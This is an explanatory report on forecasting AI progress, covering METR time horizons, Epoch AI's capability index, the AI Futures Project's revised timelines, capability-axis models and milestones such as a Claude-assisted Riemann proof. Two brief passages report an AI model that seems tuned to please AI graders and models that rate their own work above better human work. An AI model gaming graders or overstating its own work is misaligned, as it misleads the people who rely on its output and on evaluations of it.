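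Epoch AI tried something similar with tasks from its own work, using a finer grading scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it graded six recent models by hand against what it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to recognise which findings were important. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

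Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but on the real tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. If we treat these grades as scores on an ordinary benchmark, the 17-percentage-point gap would correspond to about 4 points on the index with a slope like ARC-AGI's, or 11 with one like WeirdML's. At 14 index points a year, that is roughly three and a half to nine and a half months of progress.

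One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch AI's staff were grading against their own habits. But users noticed something similar. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the model as very intelligent but very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This could be one reason a model does better on automatically graded tests than when people use it, though his evidence is mostly users' impressions. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI has more to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

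### Why ability is uneven

The most common explanation is that AI companies can most easily train models on work that a program can check. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for each of a model's many attempts. A program can test code in seconds, but if a person needed half an hour to grade each attempt, a million attempts would take about 250 working years. Some work can't be graded quickly even with unlimited money, because it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good one. Mathematics is close to ideal for this kind of training because, as one reader of METR's early comparison pointed out, it requires no images or outside tools, and the answers are already known.

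Training data is another possible explanation. People have published vast amounts of code and many worked solutions to maths problems, but far fewer recordings of someone clicking through an office program. A third is company priorities. Developers chose to work on programming and mathematics, and might have made faster progress on other kinds of work if they had chosen those instead.

The causes matter to a forecaster because some last longer than others. A company can change its priorities within months and can buy or record missing data in perhaps a year or two, but nobody has a quick way to grade research taste. Forecasters can't separate these causes by looking at the fastest-moving fields, because mathematics, for example, is checkable, well documented and a priority.

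Cases where only some of the possible causes are present are more informative, and they don't all support the popular explanation. OpenAI has strong reasons to want good inference code, and a program can check whether such code runs and how fast, yet its agents do worst at writing it. They may lack data, since companies keep most of these systems private, or they may struggle because the code has to fit a large, complicated system they don't know well. WeirdML is also graded automatically, but it is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. If that is because companies haven't been training for it, the result is evidence that companies' priorities affect the trend.

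Tesla's self-driving showed the slowest progress that METR measured, even though Tesla had plenty of driving data, an obvious commercial motive, and a clear enough sign of failure whenever a driver took over. Driving is a physical task done by a different kind of AI system, so its progress may follow a different pattern. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that money and data will quickly fix whatever is lagging.

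### Whether weak areas are catching up

A reader of METR's early comparison noticed that horizons had mostly been growing faster in the fields where they were shorter. This would be good evidence that those fields were catching up if the starting values were reliable, but random error can produce the same pattern. For example, the true horizon in two fields might rise from 10 minutes to 80, which is three doublings. If the first measurement is 5 minutes in one field and 20 in the other, and the later ones are correct, the horizon will seem to have doubled four times in the first field and only twice in the second. METR's starting values could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

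The more careful comparisons look mostly parallel:

| Lagging area | Compared with | Difference in level | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, to March 2025 | Software and reasoning | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Cyber, to February 2026 | METR's software tasks | About 4 times shorter for Opus 4.6, partly because of token limits | 4.7 and 4.2 months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, March to October 2026 | METR's newest tasks | About 12 times shorter | About 5 and 3.6 months |
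| Tesla's self-driving, to 2025 | Maths contests | Not comparable | About 20 and 3 months |

Computer use and cyber remained behind the stronger areas but improved at about the same rate. Tesla's self-driving fell further behind every year. No weak area in the table is clearly catching up, although the newest cyber results might turn out to show that cyber is.

Success on OpenAI's longer internal tasks was catching up with success on its shorter ones, but progress on all of them was slower than on METR's benchmark. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled 1.4 times in those seven months, compared with the 1.9 doublings expected at METR's latest rate. Naam, who relies on the 80% horizon, concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing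 rapidly. At the 50% horizon, the gap grew by half a doubling, which a change in the tasks researchers delegate could explain on its own.

Fields with slow progress may also be missing from the evidence. METR points out that people may tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon, and that a test has to be cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train on. Its comparison included almost no fields with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. The benchmarks test hardly any of the skills needed for management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

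## Turning the trend into a date

A forecaster who has a current horizon, a doubling time and a threshold can get the date from one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

METR's latest figures are a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The usual thresholds are a month of full-time work, which METR counts as 167 hours, and a year, or about 2,000 hours. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical slow field with a horizon of 16 minutes, 100 times shorter than METR's, and a doubling time of 17 months.

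| Kind of work | Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | One work-month | 2.6 | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| METR's tasks | One work-year | 6.2 | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| Slow field (illustrative) | One work-month | 9.3 | 13 years | About 2040 |

The slow field starts 6.6 doublings behind. At METR's rate of improvement, that would delay the work-month by two years. The other ten years of delay come from the field's slower growth.

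When METR did this calculation in March 2025, it expected models to reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The best model then had a horizon of 59 minutes, so at one doubling every seven months the threshold was 7.4 doublings away, in mid-2029. The new date is 22 months earlier. About 13 of those months come from horizons having already grown faster than the seven-month trend implied, and nine come from assuming that the faster growth will continue. (METR changed its tasks in between, so the split is rough.)

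The calculation predicts only that in September 2027 models will complete about half of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in May 2025 that people were reading METR's study as a forecast of AGI within five years, when it offered little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. The threshold is also far beyond the original data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the first horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and a work-year is 250 times as long.

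### Which curve to extend

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If each instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the next few take 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months. The horizon then reaches one work-year after 17 months instead of 22, and 100 work-years after 27 months instead of 46. Infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches the same two thresholds after 29 and 87 months.

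AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show when the trend would bend upward, and it depends on what a very long horizon means. In the 2025 data, METR compared the exponential with a straight line in minutes and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted substantially better than either.

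Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed the opposite bend. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The horizon can never exceed γ, and it grows fastest when it is half of γ. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

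The comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total, while a 100% error on a five-minute horizon adds 25, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they had fitted it to. They acknowledge these limits.

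Their second model explains why a slowdown might be coming. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, with halfway points in November 2024 and June 2026, so reasoning could keep the horizon growing while base models level off. Growth stops when reasoning levels off too, unless another technology of similar importance arrives. This model stays close to METR's extrapolation until early July 2026 and then flattens.

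Later data don't fit either version. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the halfway point. GPT-5 came out two months after the single curve's halfway point, with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks in November 2025. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 had a longer horizon, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. In the two-part model, reasoning can at most double after its halfway point, and METR's seven-month trend was near five hours in July 2026. If base models have levelled off, as Ge and colleagues suppose, the horizon could rise to only about ten hours, but public models reached 27 hours by November.

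METR's old trend was also too low, since it would have reached only seven hours by then. The new figures don't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling, either. On such a curve, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − horizon ÷ ceiling). With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours would still be 97% of its initial rate, a difference too small to detect in METR's data, yet the horizon would never reach a work-year. Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They were right about that, although their own curve failed within months. We can't tell from past horizons whether AI companies will find another improvement as large as reasoning, because that depends on research.

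### AI 2027 and its successor

The best-known dates based on time horizons come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It recommends Kokotajlo partly because his 2021 blog post got most of the next five years right. It also lists his misses, including American limits on chip exports and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which happened earlier than he had predicted.

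The group forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be if each coder were replaced by 30 copies of the best one, all working 30 times as fast. One model extended METR's horizons to the length such a coder would need, with an allowance for AI speeding up AI research along the way. With median settings, it gave September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially and January 2027 if they grew faster than exponentially. A second model, "benchmarks and gaps", accounted more directly for the difference between tests and real work by forecasting when AI would saturate a research benchmark, then adding time for the ways real engineering is harder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, distrusted the models enough to put his own median at 2030.

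The AI Futures Model replaced both in December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The forecaster extends METR's 80% horizon and guesses the length at which coding is fully automated. For Kokotajlo this was three years of work.
2. The model converts that length into the effective compute a developer would need.
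3. It projects the growth of computing power and research staff, which may slow as companies run short of chips, money or people.
4. It adds the help that AI gives to research, then repeats the calculation many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

Later stages cover "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's counts as a superhuman AI researcher and would make human AI researchers obsolete.

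With Lifland's median settings, the new model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The group breaks down the five years:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computers for experiments as well as people | About 1 year |
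| New settings, mainly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |

The two-year item includes an outright error in the old model, which implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress at first, but the effect fades. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from partial automation, partly because of a bug. Of the items that make up the five years, only the last involved new data about AI, and only in part. The rest came from reconsidering how research works.

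People outside the group often interpret the change as a judgment about AI's progress. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Progress was indeed slower, but that explains little of the delay.

Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. He said he didn't know whether it would take a one-month horizon or a 100-year one. That range covers ten doublings, or 4.7 years at the five-and-a-half-month doubling time he then assumed. The choice of curve mattered about as much. Replacing his faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one moved the date to 2034, and a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. He also expected growth to slow soon, because companies had scaled up reinforcement learning quickly from a small base and couldn't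 continue at that pace once it took up most of their training compute.

### Three revisions in 2026

The slowdown didn't happen. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After switching to METR's revised tasks and adding newer models, the group cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his threshold from three years to one.

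A plain exponential gives a rough estimate of how far each of his changes moves the date. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, chosen for round numbers, three years of work is 12.6 doublings away and one year is 11. The shorter doubling time brings the three-year threshold forward by 19 months, and lowering the threshold to one year brings the date forward by another six. His actual median moved by only about a year and a half, because the full model includes many other factors.

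In August the group stopped relying on task length alone. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. The favoured replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecaster assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

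months to wait = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The first row below uses those values, and each of the others changes one of them:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
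| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The full model implies a threshold of 32. The choice of threshold hardly changes the date, which is an improvement on a threshold that could be anywhere between a month and a century. But the date now depends on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. The figure of 1.04 is the bottom of the range METR found in a study of developers, and METR thought the study's figures were too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, the answers from Anthropic's staff averaged 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened it to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend, and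 Kokotajlo settled on five after hearing from other researchers.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and company revenue, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the settings for all three. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favored the answers they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results first.

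The same update corrected a double count. Observed progress already includes whatever help AI gives to researchers. If a forecaster treats the observed rate as the rate people would achieve alone, and then adds a speed-up for AI, the forecast date will be too early. The group had been doing this, but the error was small while AI's help was negligible.

It also checked progress against *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Averages like this can hide large differences between measures. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that an earlier figure of 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, by the group's own estimate, was at only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

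The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland had expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group's forecasters all now think one will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

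| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | AI gives research less help at first; slower growth in computing and staff |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time; lower threshold (Kokotajlo) |
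| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027, from about 2030 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Doubling the pace doesn't by itself move the date to 2027. If the milestone was due in mid-2030, it was 43 months away. At a steady twice the pace, the wait falls to about 21 months, or autumn 2028. Even at three times the pace, the top of METR's range, it falls to 14 months, or January 2028, and at 1.3 times, the bottom of the range, it falls to 33 months. Lifland's earlier date must also have already allowed for some help from AI. The new forecast therefore requires the acceleration to keep growing as each model helps to build the next, or some other reason to think the milestone is closer.

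METR's evidence for such a loop is mostly secret. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones says the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who is far more alarmed, also wants more and better evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also wonders why forecasters didn't believe the companies until METR's visit, since the companies had been saying the same thing for months.

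### The missing ten-minute AGI

All these dates rest on the assumption that a horizon on test tasks is evidence about jobs. Anson Ho, who later led the work on Epoch AI's index, questioned this soon after METR's first study. Most emails take less than an hour to write, so Ho (2025) asks in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why billions of people still write their own if AI can do most one-hour tasks.

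Part of the answer is that a time horizon is specific to a field. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that applied METR's approach to chess. By that measure, computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and some researchers at the time regarded chess as a step toward general intelligence. Some of the rest is that horizons were far shorter for computer use, and that some jobs need high reliability.

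Ho's most interesting reason is that models lack the context for real work, whereas a test task comes with everything needed to solve it. He went through emails he had received, including one about a possible job, one following up a conversation and one asking for comments on a draft. A model could write a fluent answer to any of them in seconds, but it wouldn't know what two people had said in a corridor or which opportunities he wanted to pursue. To supply that knowledge, people would have to record much of their working lives and solve the resulting privacy problems.

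Ho also considers an AI that could do every one-second task. It couldn't run the whole economy, even though people can in principle split any job into one-second steps, because each step depends on the others and someone has to work out which step caused a failure. For the same reason, a forecaster needs some further argument to move from "AI can do month-long tasks" to "AI can do a job made up of month-long tasks".

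Thomas Kwa of METR replied that he broadly agreed about fields. One commenter expected slower progress on tests closer to economic value, but Kwa predicted that such tests would be harder by a constant factor and that performance on them would improve at similar rates. Ho also thought METR's doubling time deserved more attention than the horizon.

The disagreement matters for the date. If horizons on real tasks are 12 times shorter, they reach a work-month 3.6 doublings later, a delay of 13 months at METR's rate. If progress on real tasks is also half as fast, the delay is three years and the gap keeps widening.

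### Extrapolated horizons and work inside OpenAI

By November 2026 there was some data on real work, which Naam compares in *The Real World vs the Graphs* with what forecasters would have expected. METR has not measured an 80% horizon for every recent model, so he estimates the missing ones from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points, or every 4.3 months at 14 points a year. This gives him the 33-fold gap for OpenAI and the 41-fold gap for Google. *AI 2027* had models completing months-long software tasks by then, and he estimates that this forecast was more than 100 times too high.

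He accepts that fast growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, which is only about seven doublings. His main objection is that real work isn't improving fast enough to do so, and at 80% success the figures from OpenAI support him. The next table extends the two horizons calculated earlier from its success rates, assuming that each keeps growing as it did from March to October:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Wait for the work-month | Date |
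|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 31 months | Spring 2029 |
| 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 14 years | 2041 |

The same tasks and agents give dates 12 years apart. The 80% row closely resembles the invented slow field at the start of this section, but it is much less reliable than the other row because it lies outside the range of OpenAI's data and a small change in the success rates would move the date by years. Naam's claim that real work lags behind the benchmark is well supported, but the evidence that the lag is growing quickly is much weaker.

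Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a very different estimate of the gap. It puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and finds no sign that the difference is growing rapidly. At the current rate of growth on METR's tasks, that would delay a forecast by four to six months. The same analysis puts horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, though its author had expected only a factor of four. Even within programming, then, horizons vary by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on the type of task.

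The AI Futures Project had also anticipated a gap, as Naam acknowledges, and its thresholds allow for one. If a programmer's hardest assignments take a month, requiring a three-year horizon on METR's tasks allows for real work being 36 times harder, slightly more than Naam's figure for OpenAI. Kokotajlo's one-year threshold allows for a factor of 12, which matches the gap at 50% success but is smaller than the gap at 80%. Neither threshold accounts for the possibility that AI improves more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

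Switching to coding uplift is a better answer, because uplift already describes real work and needs no conversion. But measuring it means comparing how fast programmers work with and without AI, which is difficult because many no longer want to work without it.

### Which input moves the date most

To compare the inputs, we can start from the work-year on METR's tasks, 22 months away, and change one thing at a time:

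| Input | Values tried | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 work-month to 100 work-years | 9.5 to 46 months |
| Gap between METR's tasks and real work | 2.5-fold to 33-fold | 27 to 40 months |
| Shape of the curve | Each doubling 10% shorter or 10% longer than the last | 17 or 29 months |
| Doubling time | 5 months (OpenAI's tasks, 50% success) | 31 months |
| | 7 months (METR's original trend) | 43 months |
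| | 19 months (OpenAI's tasks, 80% success) | Almost 10 years |

The date depends most on the doubling time, because it sets how long every remaining doubling takes, while changing the threshold or the gap only adds or removes a few doublings. Going back to a seven-month doubling time would delay the date of reaching a work-year as much as raising the threshold about 60-fold. AI's help with research also affects the date by changing the doubling time, which is why METR's report on one company could move Lifland's date by years.

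The shape of the curve affects the date little when the threshold is six doublings away, but a great deal when it is twelve or more away. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, which had a distant threshold, the shape changed the date by five years. If the curve speeds up enough, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the trend reaches 100 work-years less than ten months after it reaches one. An S-curve with a low ceiling gives no date if the threshold is above the ceiling.

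## Forecasting with several measures instead of one

Each date so far comes from extending a single line. This is a problem when the event involves comparing models with people, because the two find different things hard, but a single scale implies that whichever scores higher on it will do better on every test. A forecaster who uses several scales gets several dates and needs a rule for combining them.

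### Four abilities for each test-taker

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the ECI that estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. The test-takers include people, whose scores the lab collected from other studies and sorted into nine tiers, from average people to committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, experts in the right field scored 81.2%. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

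The equation extends the one behind the ECI:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and each a is the weight of the corresponding ability in the benchmark. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. For a simple example with two abilities, suppose a puzzle test depends only on puzzle skill and a knowledge test only on knowledge, both with a difficulty of 1. In a mixed test, both skills have a weight of 1 and the difficulty is 2, and guessing earns nothing.

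| Test-taker | Puzzle skill | Knowledge | Puzzle test | Knowledge test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | −1 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| AI model | −1 | 3 | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| All-rounder | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The person and the AI model can now each win on one test, but they tie with the all-rounder on the mixed test because the equation adds the skills, which lets a strong one make up for a weak one. If the mixed test needed both skills at once, multiplying the two chances of success would make more sense. The all-rounder would then score 25% and the other two about 10%. The lab tried a version that multiplies, but the fit didn't converge. A compromise between adding and multiplying converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. The lab kept addition because the data couldn't support the alternative, so its choice isn't evidence that skills can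 replace one another in a real job.

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, partly because the lab counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. The program must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such a table equally well, and some of the first runs found one set of axes while the rest found another.

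The lab added two assumptions to make the runs agree. The first ranks the human tiers, so that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The second, weaker assumption is that each release in a model family improves on the last unless the scores indicate otherwise. The runs still disagreed with only the first assumption, but all ten found the same four axes once the second was added. When the lab used three axes with both assumptions, the runs disagreed again, so the choice of four depends partly on where the fit happened to converge.

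The lab estimated how well each version would predict a score left out of the data, using the logarithm of the probability the version gave to the true score. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 (± 33) in total, and the two added assumptions accounted for only about 107 (± 18) of that. This is a large gain, but the comparison includes people and the tests that people find easy, where a single axis does worst. In Zhu's study, which covered only AI models, three factors predicted a withheld benchmark only slightly better than a plain average. The extra axes probably matter most for comparisons with people.

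### A separate date for each axis

The lab named the axes after the tests that depend on them most. It then measured the rate of progress among the record-setting models on each axis over a year and a half and extended that trend to the human tiers.

| Axis | Tests that define it | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | About level with skilled generalists | Experts in spring 2027, top performers in mid-2028 |
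| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro | About to reach skilled generalists | Committees of experts in mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Probably above every human tier | Already passed |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | No recent scores | None |

These dates come from six of the ten runs. The other four produced the same axes but placed the human tiers differently. On the agentic axis, the tiers were 2.7 units lower on average, so AI would soon pass all of them. On the fluid intelligence axis, they were 0.7 units higher, which put the best models below the average person. Both solutions explain the scores equally well. The number of runs that end at each solution can depend on where the runs started, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean that the first set of dates is 60% likely.

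Much of this uncertainty comes from gaps in the human scores. The lab's table has no human score for any of the three tests that the lab says define the agentic axis (GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro). All of the table's scores for individual experts come from science and mathematics tests. Because no expert has a puzzle score, the spring 2027 date for matching experts at puzzles rests on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists, and on whatever puzzle skill the science tests require.

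The science axis includes many human scores, but it is of little use for forecasting how well models can do research. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. Every model since 2023 has scored above the human tiers on this axis, including some too unreliable to be trusted with an experiment. The lab concludes that these tests mostly measure broad but shallow knowledge of a field.

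### Rating tasks by what they demand

The lab's axes are derived from the scores, so new models or tests can move them. The alternative is to define the scales first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It gives instructions for rating any question on 18 dimensions, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Most of the scales run from 0 (not needed at all) to 5 or more. For academic knowledge, level 1 is elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study. For the amount of work, each level above the lowest stands for about ten times as much human time as the level below it.

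GPT-4o applied the instructions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other dimension. Adding another model to the study doesn't change the other models' ability scores, whereas adding one to the ECI can.

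Zhou and colleagues give an example with four dimensions. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability of 2.25 exceeds the average demand of 1.25, so a forecaster who compared averages would expect the model to succeed. But the task needs level 4 on the second dimension, where the model is at 2, so the model will probably fail.

The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. A set of civil service exam questions that is supposed to test logical reasoning also requires substantial amounts of almost every other ability rated. A forecaster who fits a trend to its scores and calls it "reasoning" is therefore partly tracking knowledge. This matters because knowledge and reasoning improve for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason at length improves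 logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. If companies stopped building larger models, reasoning could keep improving while knowledge stalled.

The researchers tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions each model would get right. They compared these predictions with those of a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The first measure below is the chance that a predictor ranks a question a model answered correctly above one it answered incorrectly. Random guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

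| Questions come from | Correct ranking, ADeLe | Correct ranking, fine-tuned model | Calibration error, ADeLe | Calibration error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks the two methods rank questions equally well, though ADeLe's predictor trained in four seconds and the other took 300 hours on one chip. ADeLe does better on new questions, with a larger advantage in calibration than in ranking. It has two drawbacks for forecasting. The predictor has to learn from the results of the model it makes predictions about, and those results don't yet exist for a model of 2028. It also lost the most accuracy on reasoning models. For o1, the ranking figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, partly because the collection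 has too few hard questions.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab merged ADeLe's 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted trends in the scores of 21 models. Almost all the trends are close to straight lines, and all have passed level 5. Scores above that level are extrapolations, since no question has a rating above 5. The data include no Claude models and no tasks with tools or images, so they miss much of what the agentic axis is supposed to measure.

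The lab also found that the method can hide weaknesses. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1. The model fails because it doesn't know the science. ADeLe counts this as a failure in mathematics, the dimension with the higher demand, and leaves it out of the science score. An uneven model therefore looks more even than it is, which makes its weakest skill harder for a forecaster to find.

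### Tracking named achievements

Vaintrob distrusts the units of most benchmarks and would rather track milestones. A milestone either has happened or hasn't, so a forecaster doesn't need units or a link function, though each milestone has to be worded carefully.

In August and September 2025, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a prize of $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, after about six weeks of work with Claude. The date of the milestone depends on how one words it:

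| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| AI substantially assists in a proof | 20 November 2026 |
| Proof-checking software confirms the proof | 21 November 2026 |
| AI finds a proof with no human direction | Not yet, since Alpöge steered the search |
| Someone understands the whole proof | Not yet |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | Late 2028 at the earliest |

The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A forecaster who had used the prize as the criterion would have to wait at least two years after the mathematics was done for an institution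 to act.

Reaching a milestone is also weak evidence about neighbouring abilities. Three days before Alpöge's announcement, Epoch AI reported that none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any of its own research tasks. Until a milestone is reached, a forecaster who watches only for that event can't tell whether it is a month or ten years away.

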